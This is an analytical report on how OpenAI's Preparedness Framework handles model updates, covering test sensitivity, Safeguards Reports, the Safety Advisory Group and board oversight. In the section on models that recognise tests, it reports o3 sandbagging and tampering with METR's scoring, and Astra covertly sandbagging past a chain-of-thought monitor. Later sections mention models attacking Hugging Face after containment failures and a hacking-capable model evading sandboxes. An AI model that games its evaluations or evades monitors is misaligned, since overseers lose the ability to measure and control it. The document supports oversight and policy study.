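The more sensitive tests lead to 3.6 extra deep dives a year. If each delayed a release by three weeks, they would add about 11 weeks of delay a year, spread over several products. They would also reduce the chance of missing a threshold crossing from roughly one in five to one in 25. The delay seems justified because the framework concerns harms that could kill thousands of people. Even so, a company that releases something every two or three weeks would feel pressure to choose the less sensitive tests.

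The calculation assumes that the tests miss each crossing independently, but both updates might gain a skill that none of the tests measures. If the tests always caught both crossings or missed both, the first set would miss both 10% of the time instead of 1%. Testing the next release would not help much, because the tests still wouldn't measure that skill.

OpenAI would also have difficulty finding out which column it was in. If it orders deep dives only after an alarm, it will learn about false alarms but rarely about misses. To find misses, it also has to investigate some models that scored below the threshold, which is a good reason for the periodic deep dives in version 2. Even then, it would have few real crossings to learn from. Tests with 90% recall would catch ten crossings in a row about 35% of the time, so a perfect record over several years would not show that recall was 98%.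 Version 2 sets no target for recall or precision.

Chance is another source of error, especially on small tests. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its published margins of error could be too narrow for these tests. The margins reflected how a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions, but did not fully account for how its results would vary on different questions.

### What a score can establish

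Many of these tests cover only part of what a dangerous task requires. In its May 2026 governance document, OpenAI says that failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

A high score on such a test cannot prove that the model is dangerous. This makes low scores more informative, but only if the testers got the model's best performance. Even then, a low score cannot quite prove that the model is safely below a threshold. OpenAI regards every score as a lower bound, and the model might do better with another method.

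The size of the gap therefore matters, because a near miss on a given test deserves less confidence than a wide one. In one Critical biology test, Astra had to predict how well variants of a harmless virus shell would package genetic material. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so Astra had not narrowed the gap. On a test of whether bat coronaviruses could enter mammalian cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The gaps on the two tests can't be compared directly because their scales differ.

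ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the High biology test that Astra did not pass, is harder to interpret. Its questions are about fixing mistakes in published laboratory procedures. The median expert scored 42% in OpenAI's baseline, and in April 2025 the helpful-only version of o3 scored higher than that with web search. Astra, a far stronger model in most respects, scored 41% about 17 months later, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. Fixing these procedures may depend on experience that models still lack, some of the questions may have poor answer keys, or the setups may have differed too much to compare. A deep dive could establish why Astra scored no higher, but until then this result is weak evidence that it lacks laboratory skill.

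A test that can only rule a capability out is of little further use once a model passes it. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This cautious choice reduces the harm that a weak proxy can do. But after OpenAI has placed a model at High on this basis, repeating the same test on the next update will not show whether the model is just above the threshold or far beyond it. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people could change its view of Astra's biology rating.

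### Models that recognise a test

Automated screening also assumes that a model tries its best. A model that recognises a test might not behave as it would in real use. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will break a rule when it has the chance, but it also affects tests of ability if the model sandbags (deliberately does badly).

At the first launch under version 2, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that o3 sometimes sandbagged in its tests, even when the instructions gave it no goal. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that o3 tried to cheat its way to a high score in about 1% of attempts at METR's tasks. On one task, making a piece of software run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing how the test measured time. METR scored successful cheating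 as zero, but an automated test that missed it would have overstated o3's ability. Sandbagging would lead to an underestimate. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal it.

OpenAI tested sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by telling Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system, the monitor, checked Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught nearly all such answers.

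A drop of that size could change a screening result. It would lower Astra's unadjusted TroubleshootingBench score from 48% to about 33%, below the 36.4% threshold. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to without being told. To look for signs of such a tendency, OpenAI measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded or monitored, and whether the model then acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. But this method depends on the model writing such thoughts down. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

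Version 2 lets OpenAI address sandbagging either by using an elicitation method that overcomes it or by replacing the score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The first remedy is plausible because fine-tuning a model on correct answers might recover a hidden skill. The second requires OpenAI to suspect sandbagging, and Astra's results make that harder to rely on.

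### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to assess OpenAI's new models, and that some tests had run on earlier versions of a model instead of the one the company released.

OpenAI's account of o3 and o4-mini, published the same month, partly supports this. METR's work took 15 days and used earlier checkpoints of both models. OpenAI says that outside assessors, as a group, received early checkpoints and final release candidates. Its own staff ran scalable evaluations during training and on intermediate checkpoints, then a last automated round on the final candidates.

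This arrangement is reasonable if little changes between the checkpoint and the release. People do the slow testing on an almost finished model, and automated tests then check for a late jump in ability. But they can detect only the changes they measure. If the final weeks of training had made o3 more inclined to cheat, a test of biology knowledge would not have revealed it.

Heidecke replied that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". Human experts could hardly repeat the same tests on every version, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many dangerous updates its automated tests miss.

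In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute still had only limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model carries out long tasks. OpenAI has since become more willing to delay releases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use and then to public release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, and gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

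## When does an update need a new Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report?

Every covered update needs a Capabilities Report before release. If the model is at High or Critical capability, it also needs a Safeguards Report, though OpenAI can often rely on one it wrote for an earlier model. The main difficulty is judging how much of the old evidence still holds after the update.

### What the reports contain

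A Capabilities Report, which OpenAI formerly called the "Preparedness Scorecard", contains the results of the scalable evaluations and any observations that affect how to interpret them. For Astra, these observations would include the questions it refused and the old browser flaws it may have memorized in training.

For a Safeguards Report, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result it must achieve. The finished report also includes evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any important limitations.

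Part of a report for a model with High capability in biology might look like this. The routes are invented, but the tests follow examples in version 2.

| Route to harm | Safeguard | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A novice asks for help growing a known pathogen | The model refuses | How much effort experts need to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusal) |
| A novice splits the request into many innocent-looking questions | Monitoring of usage patterns | The share of staged attempts that the monitor catches, and how quickly |
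| A banned user comes back under another name | Identity checks | How many accounts testers can open without detection |
| A thief tries to copy the weights | Security controls | Attempted break-ins by security testers |

OpenAI used to assess safeguards by rerunning the capability evaluations with the safeguards in place, an approach it calls flawed in version 2. A model that refused every question would score zero, but that would not show whether an attacker could get the answers by rewording the questions. Testing each safeguard separately gives better evidence, but renewing it takes longer because experts may need weeks to search for new jailbreaks.

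OpenAI requires a minimum result for each safeguard but does not specify any of these minimums in version 2. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a particular problem for updates because outsiders have no stated minimum by which to judge whether the old report still holds if the updated model refuses slightly fewer dangerous requests.

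### Which models need a Safeguards Report

The required protections depend on the Tracked Category. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it publicly releases a model that reaches High capability in biology or cybersecurity. If its staff will use a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. An upgrade to an internal coding agent could therefore need a Safeguards Report even if no customer used it. For High capability in AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls, so the part of a report covering that category could be short.

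OpenAI is less clear about when it requires a safeguards report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It says it would require one for a model at High or Critical in any Tracked Category, but it lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories. The requirement might apply to every model at High or Critical, or only to those that can carry out long plans without direction.

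Work on safeguards can begin before the SAG decides that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. It did not classify Astra as Critical until 1 September.

### When an old report stops applying

The framework covers a significant change in a model's deployment conditions if the change makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights, and adding significant new features.

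OpenAI does not explain what "reasonably" means here. A sensible approach is to list the old report's assumptions and check whether they are still true. A Capabilities Report assumes that attackers will have roughly the same access and tools as the testers had. A Safeguards Report assumes specific routes to harm, specific protections and a certain level of capability.

For example, suppose OpenAI gives an existing model a tool that can place orders with suppliers. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover a model's ability to use such tools, including to order precursor materials online. If the testers had already given the model an equivalent tool, its Capabilities Report might still hold, but the Safeguards Report might not, because monitoring designed to detect dangerous advice could miss a dangerous purchase.

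The wording also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI must repeat the capability tests when a change makes only the safeguards evidence out of date. The change makes the deployment covered, and every covered model undergoes the scalable evaluations before deployment. But if the weights and tools are the same, OpenAI could argue that the model has already undergone them. That argument would be reasonable if, for instance, the change affected only identity checks.

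The phrase "no longer reasonably applicable" refers only to changes in deployment conditions, although new weights can make a report just as outdated. When the weights change, OpenAI has to use the general coverage test and decide whether an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more practical method. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under it, the company records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. OpenAI could do the same in its Safeguards Reports. If a report listed the conditions it depended on, such as a 95% refusal rate and no fine-tuning access for customers, staff could check them at each update.

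In November 2026, OpenAI described a broader practice than version 2 requires. It said that in its new safety reviews it evaluates the safeguards as well as the model, and judges whether those safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### When OpenAI can reuse safeguards

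OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. This allows it to reuse both its existing safeguards and the evidence that they work. Reusing a safeguard is usually sensible, since there is little point in building a new identity check for every model. But the more a safeguard's performance depends on the model, the less likely its old test results are to hold after an update.

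Identity checks hardly depend on the model. A monitor that reads users' requests should also work about as well as before, unless the new model attracts different requests. A monitor that reads the model's answers is more likely to need a new test, because the new model may word the same dangerous advice differently. Refusals depend on the model's weights, so even a small round of post-training could change which requests the model refuses.

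Reuse is soundest when the routes to harm, the safeguards and the model's capability are all about the same as before. A large gain in capability can make the old safeguards inadequate even if they work exactly as well as they did. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten get through. If the model gives each of them a 1% chance of causing severe harm, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 a year. If an update raises that chance to 10%, the expected number becomes one a year:

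1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1

The safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts for the risk to return to its earlier level. A Safeguards Report that recorded only the 99% success rate would not show the increase in risk, so OpenAI also needs to re-estimate the remaining risk.

A more capable model may also evade a safeguard that worked on its predecessor. One monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's covert sandbagging but missed most of Astra's, so anyone relying on the earlier result would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor worked on Astra.

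To test Astra's protections against cyber misuse, OpenAI ran regression tests, which check that the safeguards still stop every jailbreak found in earlier testing. It also began a new wave of red-teaming to look for attacks it had not seen. Regression tests are a good way to reuse earlier work because OpenAI keeps the attacks but measures the results again. However, they cannot find weaknesses that are new to the latest model, so the red-teaming is also important.

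OpenAI also says it has strengthened the cyber safeguards themselves at every launch since GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity, and for Astra it improved the safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. The basic structure of refusals, automated classifiers and later detection carried over, but this is still more new work than OpenAI's expectation in version 2 would suggest, at least in a category where capability is rising quickly.

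### Three invented updates

Suppose OpenAI fully tested a small model and found it below High in every Tracked Category. It then quantises the model, cutting its running cost by three quarters. Under footnote 6, OpenAI would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The update is probably outside the framework, so OpenAI can rely on the original test results and needs no new Capabilities Report. There was never a Safeguards Report to replace.

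OpenAI still has to decide whether the lower cost matters. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An attacker who could afford 10 attempts before can now afford 40, so the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 87%. The original tests already covered this if they allowed hundreds of attempts, but if they allowed only 10, OpenAI might have reason to believe that the model's practical capability had increased significantly. Rerunning the automated tests would be a cheap precaution, but version 2 of the framework does not clearly require it.

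The second update is a round of post-training for a chatbot already at High in biology. OpenAI wants the chatbot to explain scientific papers better and to refuse fewer harmless questions. Footnote 6 does not apply here because the original model was not below High.

If OpenAI calls the updated model a frontier model, the update needs a new Capabilities Report, at least on the broader reading of the coverage rule. If OpenAI calls it an incremental update, it could conclude that the old Safeguards Report still addresses the biology risk and that the model could not plausibly reach another threshold. In that case, version 2 would require neither report.

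Training a model to refuse fewer harmless questions may also make it answer some dangerous ones, so OpenAI should not conclude that the old report is good enough without testing the refusals again. It could reuse the identity checks and the monitoring of users' requests, but it should check that the monitor still recognises dangerous answers. If the results are worse, the old report no longer addresses the risk and the framework covers the update. Version 2 does not explicitly require OpenAI to run these tests first.

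Version 2 also doesn't make clear whether a covered update needs a completely new Safeguards Report. It describes the report as an assessment of "the given deployment", which suggests that each deployment needs its own. But the coverage rule allows an existing report to address the risks of a later deployment. A short addendum with the new refusal results would probably be enough, provided OpenAI also reassessed the remaining risk.

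In the third case, OpenAI leaves the weights of an existing model unchanged but lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. The model was below High in every category when OpenAI tested it. Allowing fine-tuning is one of OpenAI's examples of a significant change in deployment conditions, but the framework covers the change only if an existing report no longer reasonably applies.

If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, the old Capabilities Report probably doesn't cover the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI ran its tests on a version that almost never refused, so the results already account for customers who train away the refusals, but not for those who teach the model something new, such as what a laboratory has learned from years of failed experiments. OpenAI should therefore fine-tune the model as a capable attacker would, run the scalable evaluations on it, and write a new Capabilities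 Report. It can reuse the test questions and indicative thresholds, and compare the new scores with the old ones to see how much fine-tuning adds.

If the model stays below High after this treatment, OpenAI does not need a Safeguards Report. If it reaches High, OpenAI needs one before offering customers fine-tuning. The safeguards might include screening customers' training examples and testing the fine-tuned models. OpenAI would still host those models, so it could also monitor their use and ban accounts.

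OpenAI cannot realistically write a report on every model that customers fine-tune, so its reports have to cover the worst that those customers could plausibly do. To test for this, OpenAI has to choose how strong an attacker to imitate, since someone with 100 fine-tuning examples might achieve much less than someone with a million. It could reduce the capability it needs to test for by limiting the number of examples or offering fine-tuning only to trusted customers.

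If the original model had already been at High, OpenAI would almost certainly need a new Safeguards Report, because the old one would probably have relied on refusals that customers could now remove.

### What the public sees

The Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report are internal documents for the SAG. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to release both publicly with each new model, but OpenAI did not promise this. When it announced version 2, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and others. OpenAI usually publishes these findings in a system card, which can summarise the internal reports without reproducing them.

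The promise in version 2 itself applies to "major deployments". For these, OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive information. For a model beyond High, it will also describe the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise the results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

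OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish the minimum result for each safeguard or its estimate of the remaining risk. Readers could therefore be unable to tell whether the safeguards met OpenAI's standards, even if a system card contained everything on OpenAI's list.

Like the 2025 version, the 2023 version did not promise to publish the full reports. It said only that OpenAI would produce risk scorecards and detailed reports. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, said that committing to publish the reports would be an improvement.

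OpenAI does not say whether "major" refers to a model's capability, its number of users or how much it differs from earlier models. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched the day before it published version 2, suggests how much the definition matters. According to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025), OpenAI released the model without a system card, and a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model". Yet GPT-4.1 was still available in ChatGPT in January 2026, when OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that it would retire the model there the following month. Such a model might qualify as major if the word meant widely available, but if it means frontier, the model can remain in public use for months without OpenAI having promised any disclosure.

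Some changes don't need a system card. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt (the model's standing instructions). A full report on biology and cybersecurity would have been excessive. But for a post-training update to a model at High, a release note about tone would leave out the information that matters most for severe risks.

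OpenAI has good reason to keep parts of a Safeguards Report secret. A detailed list of routes to harm, with the success rate of the protection against each, would help an attacker choose where to start. OpenAI could still name the earlier report it relied on and list the safeguards it retested. That would let outsiders question a decision to reuse old evidence while revealing very little to an attacker.

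## What does the Safety Advisory Group decide, and who can overrule it?

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether the framework covers an update when that is unclear, whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI Leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and the board can reverse Leadership's decisions.

### From coverage to release

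| Stage | Question for the SAG | What the SAG can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Does the framework cover this update? | Settle the question if the answer is unclear |
| After the Capabilities Report | Has the model reached High or Critical? | Find that it has, and recommend safeguards; find that it has not, and recommend no further action; or recommend a deep dive |
| After the Safeguards Report | Do the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk? | Recommend deployment; ask for more evidence that the safeguards work; or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions |

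Deciding whether the framework covers an update takes the least work and can have the largest effect, because the group has nothing more to review if it decides the update is out of scope.

For a covered update, the SAG reads the Capabilities Report. If no score has reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and stop there. It could still ask for a deep dive if, for example, the model refused many of the questions.

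The framework is less clear about what happens when a score reaches its threshold. Dismissing the result is not among the SAG's listed options, but OpenAI says only that the next steps "can include" those options, and it treats the capability finding as a holistic judgement. So the SAG could presumably decide that a model had reached the threshold without having the dangerous capability. A cautious group would want a deep dive first, but version 2 does not require one.

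At the safeguards stage, the SAG considers the model's capability, the ways it could cause severe harm, and the evidence that the safeguards work. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, so it could judge the same update differently after a competitor released a similar model.

If an update makes a model with High capability in biology easier to jailbreak, the SAG could ask for another week of expert attacks to find out how much easier. It could also recommend a better monitor or suggest releasing the update only to vetted laboratories. The SAG's listed options don't include cancelling the release, but recommending safeguards that OpenAI has yet to build would effectively delay it.

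OpenAI says the SAG will "strive" to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". This is sensible when the SAG knows which measures would work. For example, if a jailbreak depends on one new feature, OpenAI can turn off that feature and release the rest. But the SAG often won't know, and asking for more tests is one of the more disruptive things it can do because it delays the release. If the SAG tries hard to avoid disruption, it might ask for too little evidence.

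The SAG also does work that isn't tied to any one release. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. This may matter more than most of its decisions about individual updates, because if a threat model omits a route to harm, staff may build no test for it, and every later Capabilities Report could have the same gap. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, so under version 2's rules it should make a recommendation on the replacement.

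### The fast track

OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example when the company's understanding of a model's safety changes. The SAG's chair should also work with Leadership on an immediate response.

The fast track is meant for sudden dangers, not urgent launches. If researchers found that a new scaffold let a released model carry out attacks it had failed at in testing, OpenAI could use the fast track to get a quick decision. But OpenAI doesn't say who can make the request or how quickly the SAG must respond, and it doesn't promise to restrict the model in the meantime.

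A fast track also depends on someone recognising that the matter is urgent. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI's responders saw warning signs before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

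### Who sits on the group

OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew. OpenAI says this will balance continuity with fresh perspectives, and it expects the chair to rotate.

The chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs to make. Version 2 mentions no vote, so the chair could apparently recommend a release that most members opposed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not specifically promise to record dissent or pass it on to Leadership.

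Version 2 doesn't name the group's members. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for about two months. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Since the chair is supposed to rotate, she may have handed over the role before then. It is unclear who chairs the group now.

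The SAG's members therefore depend on the people they advise. A member who often delayed launches might not get a second term. Version 2 doesn't bar Leadership from appointing someone whose team built the model under review, or require members with a stake in a release to step aside. The SAG may ask outside experts for their opinion of the evidence, which would help, but it doesn't have to.

Insiders know how OpenAI trained the model, can get answers quickly, and may notice when a report leaves something out. An outside panel that met every few months would struggle to keep up with OpenAI's releases. But OpenAI could keep the insiders and still require that a few members of the group have no responsibility for products.

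### OpenAI Leadership

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI adds that Leadership can make decisions "without the SAG's participation", and explains that the SAG cannot "filibuster". This explanation suggests the rule is meant only to stop the group from blocking a decision by never reaching one of its own. But as written, the rule would also allow Leadership to decide before the SAG had met, even if the group had caused no delay. Staff would still have to submit a Capabilities Report, but Leadership would not have to wait for the group's view of it.

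Leadership's power to accept risk is also hard to reconcile with the rest of version 2. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for assessing them. If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and Leadership releases the model anyway, OpenAI has arguably broken its own rule. However, version 2 lets Leadership accept "any residual risks", so the release could also be read as permitted. The second reading seems to fit the text better, but it makes the requirement much weaker than it looks, because safeguards would be sufficient whenever the chief executive thought so.

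Even so, it is reasonable to have one person make the final decision. Members of a committee can each assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, and afterwards it may be impossible to say who was responsible. A chief executive can also stop a release immediately, or impose stricter safeguards than the SAG recommended. Safeguards require money and staff, which Leadership controls, so a group that could order safeguards but not fund or staff them might not get them put in place.

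However, the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. A single decision-maker is accountable only if someone else knows what they decided and can do something about it. The power to designate another person makes accountability harder, because version 2 doesn't say who is eligible or require OpenAI to name them. The designated person could be the head of the product awaiting release.

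### The board's power to intervene

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of OpenAI's board. Under version 2 it can review decisions and require reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman. Under an arrangement like version 2's, he would have helped review his own decisions. According to Obsolete, OpenAI announced that September that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee.

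The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seems to have gained power since OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, these concessions keep the SSC with the nonprofit and let it require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. They also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision, so the exact reach of these powers is uncertain.

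Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said the committee's requests for information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the board's oversight is more than a formality, though in the testimony as reported, he did not explain which models the committee delayed or what worried it.

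Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this well enough. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, and in September 2026 Kolter was the only exception. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has apparently improved on this by appointing a researcher from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to its board and to the SSC. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

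The SSC also needs to know when there is something to review. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes", but version 2 does not require anyone to tell it when Leadership rejects a recommendation from the SAG. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Automatically notifying the SSC of every rejected recommendation would take almost no effort and would direct its limited time to the cases most likely to need it.

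The board can prevent most further harm from a model OpenAI hosts by ordering it withdrawn. If OpenAI has released the model's weights, though, reversing that decision the next day is nearly useless, so the SSC would need to review it beforehand.

### What frequent releases do to the review

OpenAI sets no minimum time for the SAG to study a report, so the group could receive one on a Friday for a launch on Monday. There is also no quorum, so the chair and one colleague could handle an update if everyone else were away.

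These omissions matter more when releases are close together. If OpenAI released a covered model every 15 days and each needed both reports, the SAG would receive about 49 reports a year, or nearly one a week. Its members presumably have other jobs, so they would have to rely heavily on summaries from the staff who ran the tests. An update that looked like the last one would probably get less attention.

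More decisions also mean more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the SAG wrongly clears 2% of releases. Over 24 releases in a year, the chance of at least one mistake is 38%:

1 − 0.98²⁴ = 0.38

If Leadership caught half of these mistakes, the chance would fall to 21%. But Leadership can catch them only if it notices something the SAG missed. If it reads the same summary and trusts the same tests, its review adds little. The same is true of the SSC.

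OpenAI could require a few days' review whenever a score has reached its indicative threshold, or whenever an update would rely on an old Safeguards Report for a model at High. Most small updates would be unaffected. A minimum review period for every update would be clumsy, because it would delay trivial changes as much as important ones.

The public has no record of the SAG's reasoning. OpenAI publishes its own reasons for a major deployment, which might not reveal that the SAG advised against it. An outsider who reads that a model had sufficient safeguards can't always tell whether the SAG or Leadership reached that conclusion.

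Inside the company, an employee who asks for a summary of the SAG's recommendations could discover that OpenAI had released a model against the group's advice, although OpenAI can limit the sharing of highly sensitive information. Employees can also raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how OpenAI implements it. OpenAI promises to track reports of noncompliance, investigate them appropriately, and take corrective action if they prove true.

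These are useful protections, especially because many people at OpenAI understand the tests well enough to spot a bad argument. But an employee has to know there is something to ask about, and OpenAI doesn't promise an answer before the release. With a new model every two weeks, the summary could easily describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced. It also isn't clear that rejecting the SAG's advice would count as a violation, because version 2 allows it. The employee could still complain about how OpenAI was carrying out the framework, but that complaint would be harder to prove.

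One former employee, describing the time before version 2, told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. If other employees had the same experience, a right to request summaries addresses a real problem, but OpenAI would do better to circulate the summaries without being asked.

The SAG's role has only a weak legal basis. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it fails to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and lists the SAG's responsibilities among the commitments OpenAI left out of that document. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI does say there that the SAG's recommendations inform its written justification for accepting a model's risks, and refers readers to version 2 for more detail on who decides. But the document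 does not repeat the rule that the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a regulator might struggle to penalise OpenAI for bypassing the group.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Taken alone, "may" is weaker than the wording of version 2, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. But the new reviews also apply to earlier stages, many of which version 2 would not cover, so OpenAI may not have meant to reduce the group's role.

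### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG relies on other people to run the tests. At the end of 2025, a Preparedness team was responsible for this work, and OpenAI was looking for a new head of the team. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job listing made that person responsible for developing threat models, running capability evaluations, and working out when a model needed more safeguards. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival AI company, for the role in February 2026.

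In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also gives the company's reported reason for the change.

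"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. By 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

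The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different Tracked Categories, and The Next Web says this is not in dispute. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement does not specify whether they share staff, whether anyone now holds the title of head of preparedness, or who puts together the Capabilities Report. The title still existed in May, when OpenAI listed its holder among the people who could propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

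OpenAI has divided preparedness work among teams before. In April 2025, after an earlier head of preparedness had stepped down, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams were sharing the work, each focusing on an area such as evaluations or safeguards. The SAG began reviewing models under version 2 with that arrangement in place, so it can evidently function without a single central team.

There are good arguments for dividing the work by subject. A biologist and a security researcher need different skills, and The Next Web points out that people who work beside the engineers may find it easier to get their warnings acted on. A central team can end up writing assessments that nobody uses. But testers on a team that is trying to ship a model may feel pressure to finish quickly. How serious this is depends on whether Jain or the product managers set the testers' priorities. The statement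 names the person the research leaders report to, which is only part of the answer.

The Next Web also raises the concern that nobody has the whole picture any more. Under version 2, a team supplied the evidence and the SAG decided whether a model had reached Critical, although The Next Web writes that a named team owned that decision. The SAG still exists, so the formal responsibility has not moved. But the group has more to piece together if each research leader reports on only one category, because some risks affect several categories. OpenAI warns in version 2 that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken its protection against every other risk. The cybersecurity leader might discover the skill while the biology leader was still relying on the monitoring.

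The change also came at a bad time for continuity. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety work into its research organisation in July, the same month Agarwal left. Under Version 2, the leader of the safety organisation shares oversight of the framework with the SAG. New people can do these jobs well, but they need time to learn which old test results they can trust, and frequent updates leave them little.

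## How has OpenAI handled its updates since April 2025?

OpenAI has usually run new tests on each new flagship model and published a system card for it. Its treatment of smaller updates has varied much more, from a full system card to no safety document.

The table covers the main releases from April 2025 to September 2026. "Biology" is short for the biological and chemical category. The last column shows whether OpenAI tested each model for dangerous capabilities or relied on an earlier model's results.

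| Date | Release | Kind of change | Document | Rating | Tests behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | New model that OpenAI did not consider frontier | None | None published | None published |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | New reasoning models | System card | Below High in every category | New |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Post-training | None | None published | None published |
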